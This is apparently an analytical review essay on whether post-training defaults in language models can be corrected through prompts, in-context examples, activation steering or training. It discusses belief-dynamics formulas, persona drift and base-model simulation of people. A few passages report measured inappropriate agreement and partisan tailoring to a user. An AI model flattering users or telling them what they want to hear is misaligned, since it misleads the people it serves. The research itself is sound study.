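Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as if it were estimating which pattern of behavior a conversation calls for. Call the pattern of interest c, here blunt reviewing, and everything else c′. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the odds of c after some context x:

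p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] · [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after the context = prior log-odds + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)].

The last term is the evidence. If the line about the colleague is three times as likely to appear in a conversation that calls for blunt reviewing as in one that doesn't, it adds ln 3 ≈ 1.1 to the log-odds.

Twenty independent and equally informative examples should add twenty times as much as one. Language models gain less than that from long prompts. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume, in line with earlier measurements, that the nth example adds only A/n^α, where A and α are constants. For N examples, the total is roughly

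A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1−α).

When α is 0, the evidence grows in proportion to N. When α is 0.5, it grows with the square root of N, so four times as many examples provide only twice as much evidence.

Steering enters the same sum. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds of c rise in a straight line as the activations move along a certain direction. Adding m copies of a steering vector then raises the log-odds by am, whatever the prompt. The full formula is

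log-odds of c = b + am + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering. Because steering adds the same amount to every prompt, they describe it as a change in the prior.

### Testing the formula

The main tests used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the model would say a given statement. Each set represented a persona with a trait or outlook that the model normally disowns. The in-character answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model couldn't match the persona by agreeing with everything. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with in-character answers, and the researchers steered the model at 29 strengths. They averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples, which gave 725 averages per persona, and fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to these averages.

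To check the fit, the researchers left out a few neighboring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest. Across the five personas, the average correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98. It was about as high in Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, although the larger Llama needed only a few examples to take on a persona. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97 in the smaller Llama and 0.91 in Qwen. Its predictions were less accurate for traits the model more readily claims, such as an interest in science, where the correlation was 0.87.

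A correlation of 0.98 is impressive for a formula with four fitted parameters, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the left-out steering strengths lay between strengths used for fitting, and the test used the same numbers of examples as the fit, so it doesn't show that one could predict the effect of 128 examples after seeing only 16. Many of the probabilities were also close to 1, where any S-shaped curve would fit. The formula describes averages, so a particular set of examples could be much more or less effective.

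It also holds only for moderate steering. When Bigelow and colleagues steered harder, the answers drifted toward 50% even with many examples in the prompt. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

The lack of tests on base models is a larger gap for our question. The number b measures the starting point of a finished assistant, and we can't tell how much of it comes from post-training. A base model might also endorse these statements only rarely, since few people endorse them.

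### One sum, one direction

As the two-by-two example showed, effects that add up in behavior may still share a single number inside the model. Bigelow and colleagues assume something like this in their derivation, where a single direction represents the concept c and the activations' position along it determines the log-odds. The default sets the starting position, and examples and steering both move the activations from there.

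The persona that needed the most examples also responded least to moderate steering, as we would expect if examples and steering both worked through the same weakly represented concept. But that is one persona out of five, and a model that kept the default and the context separate until its last layer could produce the same sums. A direct test would measure how far the examples move the activations along the steering direction, and whether that distance grows as N^(1−α).

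### Working out the dose

To find the amount of context that brings a behavior to even odds, set the log-odds to zero and solve for N:

N* = [−(b + am)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose the gentle reviewer's default is −3 and γ is 0.5. If the evidence adds up linearly, each piece of context is worth 0.5 and even odds take 3/0.5 = 6 pieces. If it grows with the square root, we need 0.5√N = 3, so N is 36. Now suppose post-training mutes every piece to a tenth of its value:

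| Case | Pieces needed, linear | Pieces needed, square root |
|---|---|---|
| Default −3, γ = 0.5 | 6 | 36 |
| The same, with a default twice as strong | 12 | 144 |
| The same as the first case, with steering worth +1 | 4 | 16 |
| Default −3, context muted to γ = 0.05 | 60 | 3,600 |

At 20 words each, 3,600 pieces of context would be as long as a novel. Muting has a larger effect when returns diminish, because making each piece a tenth as effective multiplies the number needed by 100. Even odds are also a low standard. A 90% chance of bluntness requires log-odds of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which in the first case takes about 10 pieces if their effects add linearly and about 108 if the total effect grows with the square root of their number.

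We can't tell from the dose alone why a correction is hard. A default of −30 with unmuted context would also take 60 or 3,600 pieces. To distinguish a strong default from muted context, we would measure the log-odds after several doses, including doses too small to change the reply. If the effect grows with the square root of the number of pieces, nine pieces raise the log-odds by 1.5 with unmuted context but by only 0.15 when post-training has muted it, however strong the default is.

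The evidence in a description is harder to count than worked examples. Pasting in the line about the colleague 36 times would not supply 36 pieces of evidence, because the repeats add no new information. But one well-chosen sentence might provide as much evidence as dozens of examples. We know from the formula what to measure, but we can't yet use it to say how long a prompt should be.

### Does post-training change the prior or the evidence?

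In these terms, post-training could lower b, reduce γ, or both. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) describes an early attempt to find out which, by fitting a related formula to small models trained on artificial sequences. SFT shifted the models' prior toward the favored kind of sequence, but it also seemed to change what the models had learned about the sequences. The prior moved less in larger models. Because this was a toy setting, the result mainly shows that fine-tuning *can* do more than move a prior.

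Evidence from real models supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Spectrum Tuning* distinguishes prompt examples that only bring out an ability the model already has, such as answering science questions, from those that contain information it couldn't otherwise know, such as how a particular person answers surveys. When the examples contained new information, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their pretrained versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On general ability tests, they were more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2.

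So post-training had not damaged the models' use of examples in every case. The researchers suggest very strong priors as one explanation for the loss, though they didn't test it. Another possibility is that evidence in the prompt has a weaker effect on the models after post-training. The loss doesn't seem inevitable. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the base models on many tasks that require adapting to new information, these models usually matched or beat the base models on unfamiliar tasks of the same kind.

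The game experiments by Shapira and colleagues help to separate the two explanations, because context builds up as a game goes on. The table shows how many comparisons the base and post-trained models won at predicting human decisions:

| Game | First round, base to post-trained | Later rounds, base to post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
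| Persuasion | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |

Shapira and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its predicted probabilities and people's choices. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change this correlation, and adding a constant to the log-odds changes it only slightly unless the predictions cluster near 0 or 1. A fixed shift in the prior is therefore unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Post-training more likely changed how the predictions depend on what has happened in the game.

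That doesn't have to mean a weaker response to the history. Shapira and colleagues think post-trained models predict that people will behave in ways raters would approve of, whereas real players bluff and retaliate. An insulting offer could change a model's prediction a lot, and the prediction could still be wrong.

In the experiments closest to our question, nobody has varied how much context the prompts gave. Dierking and colleagues define steerability loss to include cases where a stronger prompt would still work, but their steering prompts all had about the same strength. When those prompts failed, the models chose the trained side regardless of which side the prompt requested. A longer description or a few examples might have brought back the other answer or made no difference.

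### When context bears on the decision

The hospital experiment by Greiche and colleagues shows how much the kind of context can matter. The manager's own hospital always earns more points by keeping its supplies, whatever the other hospital does. In one version of the scenario the two hospitals share a regional supply arrangement, and in the other each has its own. The table shows how many percentage points more likely the model was to send the supplies under the shared arrangement:

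| Added context | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 38.6 |
| Neutral padding | 6.7 | 23.7 |
| Generic social background | 51.1 | −2.1 |
| Descriptive grounding | 85.9 | 57.2 |
| Normative grounding | 92.0 | 77.1 |

Replacing generic background with context about the decision raised Sol's response from 51.1 to 85.9 points and Terra's from −2.1 to 57.2. Prompt length can't explain this, because both models responded less with three added sentences about inventory records than with no added context. Context about the decision also made the results depend less on wording. For Sol, the average difference between the standard wording and the alternatives fell from 27.9 points to 3.7.

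The effect is larger still on the log-odds scale. In the standard wording with no added context, Sol's probability of sending the supplies was 15.3% under separate arrangements and 37.8% under the shared one, a shift of 1.2. With descriptive grounding, the probabilities were below 0.05% and 90.3%, a shift of more than 9. The first of these is imprecise because the provider's interface often left out the less likely action. But even if it were ten times higher, the shift would exceed 7, more than enough to outweigh the default of −3 in the earlier example.

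The grounded prompts also put more emphasis on the arrangement. The prompt otherwise mentions it in only one sentence, and descriptive grounding adds three more that also differ between the two versions, so the model receives more context as well as a different kind. Four sentences contributing 1.2 each would produce a shift of about 5, which is less than the observed shift, but the sentences may not contribute equally. A fairer comparison would repeat the distinction equally often without connecting it to the manager's decision.

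We also don't know what these models' trained default is here, or whether the context opposed it. Terra is a partial exception, because in the standard wording it leaned toward sending the supplies even under separate arrangements. Normative grounding lowered that probability from 63.0% to 0.9%, but raised it from 16.8% to 89.9% in the one wording that stood out earlier. A formula that counts pieces of context would not account for this reversal, because only the phrasing changed.

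### A hint the model can repeat but may not use

The way a question is put can also determine whether context counts. Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, gave the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B 500 math problems. After the model answered, the prompt supplied an outside estimate of how likely the answer was to be right, then asked for the model's confidence in one of four ways. The table covers only low estimates, below 50%:

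| How the prompt asked | Base model: average hint and reply | Instruct model: average hint and reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered it to report the figure | 27%, 27% | 25%, 25% |
| Asked it to explain the figure, then report it | 27%, 27% | 25%, 42% |
| Asked it to choose the lower value | 27%, 90% | 25%, 25% |
| "How confident are you?" | Not reported | 25%, 65% |

The instruct model matched the figure in the hint exactly when told to, but overshot it by 40 points when asked a natural question. Its exact match on command rules out an inability to read the figure as the cause. The model seems to give the hint less weight when the question is conversational.

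Cataneo attributes the overshoot to RLHF. That explanation needs evidence that the base model follows the hint when the prompt asks the same natural question. Cataneo writes that it does, but the results table has no figure for that case. Where the table has figures for both the base and instruct models, neither is consistently easier to correct. The base model overshot by 62 points when it had to choose the lower value, while the instruct model complied. The term "RLHF" is also doubtful, since Meta's post-training of the closely related Llama 3.1 used no reinforcement learning.

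The natural question, "How confident are you?", also differs in that it invites the model to combine the hint with its own estimate, so 65% might be a compromise. If the model would have answered 95% without a hint, then the hint moved its answer by 30 points. Cataneo reports no comparison with answers given without a hint, so we can't calculate how much the hint was worth.

### Cues that nobody spells out

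In these experiments the prompt states the relevant fact outright. People more often reveal their situation through how they write. A user who sends curt, impatient messages may want blunt feedback without asking for it. Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Place*, tested whether six models detect such cues in Chinese. They rewrote 500 neutral questions in the voices of eight types of user, who differed in social power, emotional intensity and apparent expertise. Each model answered with no further information, then again with a system prompt that described the user and how to respond.

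Another model scored the replies for social appropriateness from 1 to 5. Most scores were 1 or 2 without the system prompt and 4 or 5 with it. The system prompt made the most difference when the user was an angry boss, raising the average score by 1.8 to 3.1 points, depending on the model. In one illustration, the boss asks what a body clock is and demands only the point. Without the system prompt, the reply opens with the technical term and a formal definition. When the system prompt tells the model to be submissive and concise, it replies only that a body clock is a sleep timer in the brain.

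Tian and colleagues conclude that the models have the social knowledge but don't use it unprompted. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because the system prompt supplied the right strategy as well as the user's position, and the judge scored the reply against a definition of the same type of user. A model could score well by following directions, without knowing what an angry boss wants. An intermediate condition that described the user but left out the strategy would be more informative, and closer to what we mean by a grounding signal. Tian and colleagues suspect that alignment training keeps the models from using the knowledge unprompted, but they didn't test any base models.

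Some evidence suggests that a model may register who seems to be writing but still not adapt as a person would. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained linear probes to read a model's impression of the user from its activations. The models reported their impressions inconsistently when asked directly, but the probes recovered them more reliably. The impressions also predicted how good a reply was and how much it hedged, though they may not have caused the hedging.

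Stating the situation doesn't always help either. *Examining the Role of Relationship Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) compared comments by models and by people on the same posts. Telling a model about the relationship between the writer and the reader did not make its comments more like the human ones. The two sets of comments were already quite similar, so there may have been little room to improve.

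*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models chose which potions to learn to brew in a game. The 175 people gradually explored the options, while most models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or performed poorly. A prompt explaining the conditions of the human experiment, including that the participants were students, brought GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly closer to human behavior. Measured preference profiles had a larger effect in the social value experiments mentioned earlier. That may be because a profile bears directly on the choice, while being a student has little to do with which potion to try next.

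### Judging by who acts

A model may also rely on the wrong part of a social description. *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025) describes a test on nearly 26,000 invented events, such as "a professor praises a student". Affect control theory, a sociological account of how people judge such events, predicts that the impression depends on the actor, the action and the person acted on. Most of the models relied mainly on the actor's identity and gave little weight to the other two.

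The test included base and fine-tuned models, and post-training had no consistent effect. Some models became more extreme, and others moved further from the theory's predictions. Post-training alone therefore doesn't explain the insensitivity to context in this task. However, the test compared models with a theory, not with new human judgments, and forming an impression of two strangers is different from adapting a reply to its reader. If the pattern did carry over to such replies, the word "colleague" would affect the gentle reviewer more than the fact that this colleague dislikes praise.

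### The task brings expectations of its own

A line of context competes with the rest of the prompt as well as with the trained default. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same rules but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. In each game the model could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Three models played 1,890 sessions in total, using ten personas such as a methodical reader and a collaborator who prefers conversation.

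The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the outbreak, read most when fixing the computer and tested most in the mansion. In two of the models, more talking during the outbreak went with less success, so these habits weren't simply good strategy. The exact ratios depend on which stories and personas the researchers chose, and the personas were deliberately mild. Wang and colleagues attribute the habits to associations in the pretraining text. This is plausible, but they didn't test base models.

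Stronger instructions changed the model's behavior but did not remove the effect of the story. When the prompt told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type, that type became more common in eight of nine cases, but its share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. In the ninth case, telling the model to run more tests in the mansion had no effect. Wang and colleagues think the story had already pushed testing as high as it would go. The rules may also have limited testing, because the model could run each test only once per stage.

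Personas carried over best between stories when their descriptions pointed to particular actions. Wang and colleagues replaced words like "conversation" in the collaborator's description with phrases like "dialogic sense-making". The persona's consistency across stories, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.22 to 0.01. Most of the drop came from one pair of stories, and the new wording was harder to understand as well as more abstract. But a similar change to another persona lowered its consistency from 0.86 to 0.37. So "tell her which paragraphs to cut" should work for the gentle reviewer on more kinds of draft than "she values candor".

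## When would non-separation limit correction through the prompt?

A prompt can succeed or fail at changing a default whether the model represents the default and the social context separately or blends them. Its success depends mainly on how strongly context still affects the reply. Blending matters more when the goal is to remove the default altogether, because doing so may also remove the model's responsiveness to people.

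### The argument for a limit

The case for thinking that a blended default would resist correction has four steps:

1. A prompt affects the reply only through activations, and the post-trained weights compute those activations.
2. If the default and the context share representations, the default affects how the model encodes or uses the context.
3. We therefore can't rely on context to cancel the default.
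4. Even when context produces the right reply, this doesn't show that the default is gone.

The gentle reviewer processes the line about the colleague using weights that favor gentleness, so it might treat a request for blunt criticism as a request for slightly less praise.

### What fixed weights rule out

Every prompt depends on the model's weights, including a prompt to a model that keeps its default and the context perfectly separate. This dependence therefore can't be what makes blending harmful. It also doesn't make prompts weaker than changes to the weights. Suppose the line about the colleague changes the vector entering a weight matrix W from a to a + δ, so that the output becomes W(a + δ). Without the line, we could get the same output by replacing W with

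W + Wδaᵀ / |a|²,

because multiplying the added term by a gives Wδ. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) uses this kind of link between a prompt's temporary effect and a lasting weight change to write instructions into a model permanently. But the replacement above matches the prompt for only one token at a time. It also contains W, so post-training still influences what the line does.

When a model's weights are fixed, prompting can't produce some behaviors. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers using prompts of practical length, because there are too few such prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, but 2,000 yes-or-no questions have about 10⁶⁰² possible answer lists, so most of those lists have no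 100-token prompt that produces them.

Yu and colleagues also show that if we keep adding context until the prompt is much longer than the task, the model tends to give the same answer to every query of the same length. A novel-length prompt about the colleague might produce blunt criticism that has little to do with her draft. These results are theoretical, with only small supporting experiments, so they don't establish the length at which the problem would begin.

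*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) examines which behaviors a prompt can bring out of an ideal Bayesian predictor. A long enough prompt can single out a behavior that training covered, but no amount of evidence in the prompt can bring out a behavior to which training gave a probability of zero.

They illustrated this with small networks trained to predict flips of coins whose biases ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Optimizing a short prefix could adapt a network to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, if the prefix could contain arbitrary vectors as well as ordinary tokens. But no prefix could fully adapt it to a coin that was equally likely to have a bias of 20% or 80%. Any run of flips makes the network more confident in a single range of biases, so it can't end up expecting a bias of either 20% or 80% and nothing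 in between. Changing the weights could solve this.

Blunt criticism is probably within reach of a prompt, because the base model can already write it and post-training only makes it less likely.

### Sharing a representation is not the same as muting

The argument is weakest where it infers interference from shared representations. As shown earlier, the effects of the default and the context can add perfectly even when a single number represents both. In that case, the default only increases the amount of context needed for correction.

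Sharing a direction limits correction if later layers don't distinguish between some of the values along it. Suppose they treat every value below −3 as −3. With a default of −6, the line about the colleague raises tone to −4, but the reply doesn't change. If the default and the context had separate directions, later layers could cap the default's contribution at −3 and still add the full 2 from the context.

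Post-training doesn't always weaken the effect of context in this way. Laubrock found that it made five of six models respond more strongly to a figure in the prompt, and in Gupta and Gupta's experiments DPO made a model follow the prompt more often. Dierking and colleagues cite earlier work in which models relied first more and then less on context that contradicted memorized facts during instruction tuning. The effect of post-training may therefore depend on how long it lasts as well as on what it rewards.

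Separate representations don't guarantee that correction through the prompt will work either, because a model can represent something well and still not use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on sequences of words traced from an artificial graph. The models' activations came to reflect the graph's structure about equally well whether the models had to continue the sequence immediately or first received an instruction that delayed the prediction. But the models were worse at predicting the next word after the delay, and a longer context didn't solve the problem. The researchers call such representations "largely inert".

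The warning about successful prompts holds whether the representations are shared or separate.

### Four cases

Suppose the default gives bluntness log-odds of −3, and every further line of context adds as much as the first.

| | The effects add, and each line is worth 2 | Post-training mutes the context, and each line is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared representation** | One line raises the chance of a blunt review to 27%, and two raise it to 73%. Erasing the tone direction would remove both the default and the response to the colleague. | One line raises the chance only to 5.7%, and 15 lines are needed for even odds. If the default has pushed tone into a range that later layers ignore, subtracting the default may restore the context's effect. |
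| **Separate representations** | Prompting works as well as it does with a shared representation. A researcher could also erase the default and keep the response to the colleague. | Prompting works as badly as it does with a shared representation. The model may represent the wish clearly, so strengthening its path to the reply may help more than describing the colleague again. |

A user who can only write prompts would soon notice if post-training muted the context, but not whether the representations were shared or separate. A researcher who edits the model needs to know both. One model could also fall into different cells for different requests. For example, the effects might add for essays, while post-training mutes the context for performance reviews.

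### Could a model lose its default and still respond to people?

Tam suggests that partisan generation and responsiveness to the user "may not be separable objectives". A model that is good at inferring what its user wants to hear can give different users different answers to the same question. Tam argues that when the question is political, this ability is indistinguishable from an ability to produce partisan text. If so, a developer who removed one would also remove the other.

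Tam also describes how a conversation might undo political neutrality. In the post-trained Llama, about 34 features push a typical prompt's partisan score toward the Republican side, by 0.232 in total, and about 30 push it toward the Democratic side, by 0.191, so the two nearly cancel. As the user's politics become clearer in the conversation, a small shift in the active features could push the score toward one party.

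This is a hypothesis, since the study never varied who was asking. Its steering results also count against the idea that a small shift would be enough. Adding a single feature moved the score by 1.46, about 35 times the difference of 0.041 between the two totals, but the text remained balanced.

Responding to a user also involves much more than taking the user's side. A model could adjust its vocabulary and level of detail while keeping its political stance fixed. To test whether these two kinds of adaptation can be separated, researchers could vary the user's party in some prompts and the user's expertise in others, then look for an intervention that stops the model from adapting to party but not to expertise.

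For other defaults, the concern is better founded. As described earlier, training or steering a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less responsive to good evidence. Similarly, some of the gentle reviewer's gentleness may be a sensible response to signs that a writer is nervous or inexperienced. If so, removing it everywhere would make the reviewer worse at helping beginners.

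### What would the model have done without its default?

If the colleague gets a blunt review, she may wonder whether an unbiased reviewer would have written the same one. The model never computes a second review without its default, so nobody can find the answer in its activations. Researchers have to choose a comparison instead. The base model shows what the text would look like without post-training, but it also lacks the training that makes a model a useful reviewer. The twin model described earlier shows the effect of a balanced training set, but the researchers chose that balance.

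This matters to social scientists who want to recover human behavior from a post-trained model. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers. Written as a sum, the probability of an utterance u after a conversation c is

p(u|c) = Σ p(u|c,z) · p(z|c),

where z stands for the speaker's personality, beliefs and goals, and the sum runs over all its possible values. A short description leaves many people possible, so the prediction should be varied. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of the conversation, which leaves the model with one voice.

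On this account, there is a range of natural replies behind the default, not a single one. The description "a close colleague who wants blunt criticism" fits many people, who would write different reviews of the same draft. A prompt that makes every simulated colleague equally blunt might get the average right but lose the differences between them.

### Corrections that lapse

A prompt that only outweighs the default may stop working as the conversation grows. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed models with assigned personas through long dialogues. Over time, the models' personality scores moved toward those of the same model without a persona, particularly when the dialogue had a practical goal. Safety behavior also moved toward the level without a persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation.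 One proposed reason is that the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as other text accumulates.

Information about the user can fade in the same way. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points at the start of a conversation. The table shows how much the profile still added later:

| Conversation before the test | Effect of the profile |
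|---|---|
| None | 7.0 points |
| 32,000 tokens of analytical discussion | 3.9 points |
| 32,000 tokens in the voice of the same persona | 1.8 points |

The profile may have had the smallest effect after a long conversation in the persona's voice because it repeated information already in that conversation. The small effect therefore may not mean that the model had stopped using information about the user. This explanation is less likely for the analytical discussion, where the effect still fell by 44%.

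A loss of that size could reverse a correction. Suppose the default log-odds of a blunt review are −3 and the context adds 3.5, which gives a 62% chance of a blunt review. If the context lost 44% of its effect, the chance would fall to 26%.

A developer can repeat the line about the colleague, and in long coding sessions a single reminder largely restored a model's usual manner. But a model can have a persona in its context without acting on it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies a failure in which an agent lost the system-level instruction that maintained its persona, while the conversation still contained the persona. The paper tests separately whether the persona seems to return in conversation and whether the agent acts on it again. Likewise, if a developer asks the gentle reviewer whether it remembers the colleague's wish, a "yes" doesn't prove that the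 next review will be blunt.

Drift doesn't always lead back to the default, since Lu and colleagues found that the default character can itself shift during a conversation.

### Steering simulated people

Steering avoids the problem of wording because it changes the activations directly. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared it with prompting in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. In one task, simulated people chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens (here a kind of money) and a 50% chance of a larger or smaller prize. The two options have equal expected value when the prize is 100. The table shows how large the prize had to be before the model switched to the gamble:

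| Intervention | Prize at which the model switched |
|---|---|
| None | About 125 |
| Persona described as "barely risky" | No effect |
| Persona described as "slightly risky" | 20 to 25 |
| Examples with reasoning, of which between none and all chose the gamble | 97 to 101 |
| Request to reason before answering | About 140 |
| Moderate steering with autoencoder features | Gradual change from about 75 |
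| Stronger steering with the same features | 65 to 70 |
| Steering along a probe's direction | Chosen targets from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 |

The persona prompts either did nothing or produced absurd behavior, since a 50% chance of 20 tokens is worth only 10 on average. The example prompts all moved the model close to the point of equal expected value, perhaps because the reasoning in the examples led it to calculate expected value. Changing the share of examples that chose the gamble made almost no difference. Steering gave much finer control than either kind of prompt.

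However, the probe's direction may represent the size of the prize rather than an attitude to risk. Fan and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish trials in which the model took the gamble from trials in which it didn't, and those trials differed in the size of the prize. Steering along the direction would still move the switching point, but by making the prize seem larger rather than the simulated person bolder. Moving it to a chosen target also doesn't show that the model behaves like a real person with that attitude to risk.

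The advantage of steering was smaller or absent in other tasks. When the model had to accept or reject a share of 100 tokens, varying the examples in the prompt moved its threshold from roughly 10 to 40. When it had to list uses for a brick, asking it to reason before answering raised its creativity score by 1.52 points, while steering with autoencoder features lowered it by 0.23. Steering along a probe's direction raised creativity, but by less than intended at the higher targets.

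Post-training can also affect how well steering works. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested a method for steering honesty on successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. In the ordinary assistant, the steering score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the final model. In the reasoning version, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that safety training adds filters that block persona changes, but this remains a hypothesis.

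Steering could offset the gentle reviewer's overly strong default, but the same vector would make feedback blunter for everyone. The developer would still have to decide when to apply it, or rely on the prompt to identify who wants gentle feedback.

### Training with the context present

Another approach is to train the model to use context. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) does this for facts. Ordinary instruction tuning trains a model to answer after seeing only a question. This method adds a relevant document before the answer, and trains the model to predict the answer but not the document. The model can then reduce its error by using the document instead of memorizing the fact.

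Across three base models and 11 datasets, models trained this way scored 5.5 percentage points higher on average than models with ordinary instruction tuning. On questions where the document conflicted with common knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 60.7% to 72.3%. The trained models also attended more to the document and less to their own earlier words.

Without a document, these models did about as well as the ordinary models or worse. The researchers think training had made them forget some of what they knew, and suggest switching between two models depending on whether context is available. A reviewer trained always to rely on a description of the reader might similarly behave unpredictably when the prompt doesn't provide one.

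Unlike a document, which usually contains the answer, a social description rarely contains the reply. The training in *Spectrum Tuning* is closer to our case because much of its data comes from individual people, such as one person's answers to a survey. A training sequence usually describes the task and then gives that person's answers in random order. The model learns only from predicting the answers, which it can do better by using the description and the earlier answers. A fifth of the sequences omit the description, so the model has to rely on the earlier answers alone.

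On unfamiliar multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models assigned more probability to the right answers than their base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons. Their accuracy was about the same in 10, higher in 3 and lower in 2. The differences could be small, though. Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey was 42% to 44% after this training, compared with 41% to 42% for the base models and 39% to 41% for the usual instruction-tuned models. Because the method starts from a base model, it shows how developers might preserve a model's responsiveness to context, but not how they could restore it in a finished assistant.

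Developers could also keep the default from becoming so strong. Dierking and colleagues propose choosing a target mix of perspectives and penalizing the model for departing from it. With two perspectives, the ideal result is

log-odds = (1 − α) · log-odds from ordinary RLHF + α · log-odds of the target,

where α grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary RLHF would favor gentle reviews by 4, or 98% of the time, and the target is an even mix. With α at 0.5, the model favors them by 2, or 88% of the time, so a blunt reply needs only half as much context. In a preliminary test on a version of Llama 3 8B, the method moved the model's views on one cultural dimension closer to the target while training rewarded a single side of another. The test covered default replies, so we don't know whether the models also became easier to steer through the prompt.

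### Letting a base model write

Researchers who simulate people can avoid much of an assistant's default behavior by using a base model. Kang and colleagues tested how well seven base models and their post-trained versions predicted what a person would say next on Reddit, in chats with AI assistants, and in tasks such as planning a trip. On a measure where 1 means the generated and human text are indistinguishable, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the Reddit and chat data, and the post-trained models scored much lower.

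In a typical example, a simulated traveler has a private list of preferences, and the other speaker opens by asking how they are. The human and the base model say they are fine. The post-trained model immediately asks for places with outdoor seating that are safe during the COVID pandemic. On average, the post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of this gap may come from the prompts, because the post-trained models were told to simulate a user, while the base models continued the conversation without that instruction.

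Base models sometimes wander off the subject and can lose track of a person's goals in a long conversation. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a *tandem model*, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model chooses one without editing it. The tandem model kept nearly all of the base model's similarity to human text. It also came closest to the human order of conversational moves, such as asking for something and then giving details. For sequences of three moves, its difference from the human order was 0.28, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.32 to 0.39 for the other models. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also combines the two kinds of model while they generate text, aiming for varied replies without losing quality.

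The default can still return through the choice of reply. Suppose a base model that knows about the colleague writes blunt reviews 88% of the time, as in the earlier two-by-two example. If it writes eight candidates, the chance that at least one is gentle is

1 − 0.88⁸ ≈ 64%.

A post-trained model that always picked the gentlest candidate would therefore give the colleague a gentle review about two-thirds of the time, even though the base model wrote mostly blunt ones. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the selector follow the colleague's wish, which is again the problem of correcting a post-trained model through its prompt. The task is easier here, though, because the selector only has to recognize a suitable review, not write one.
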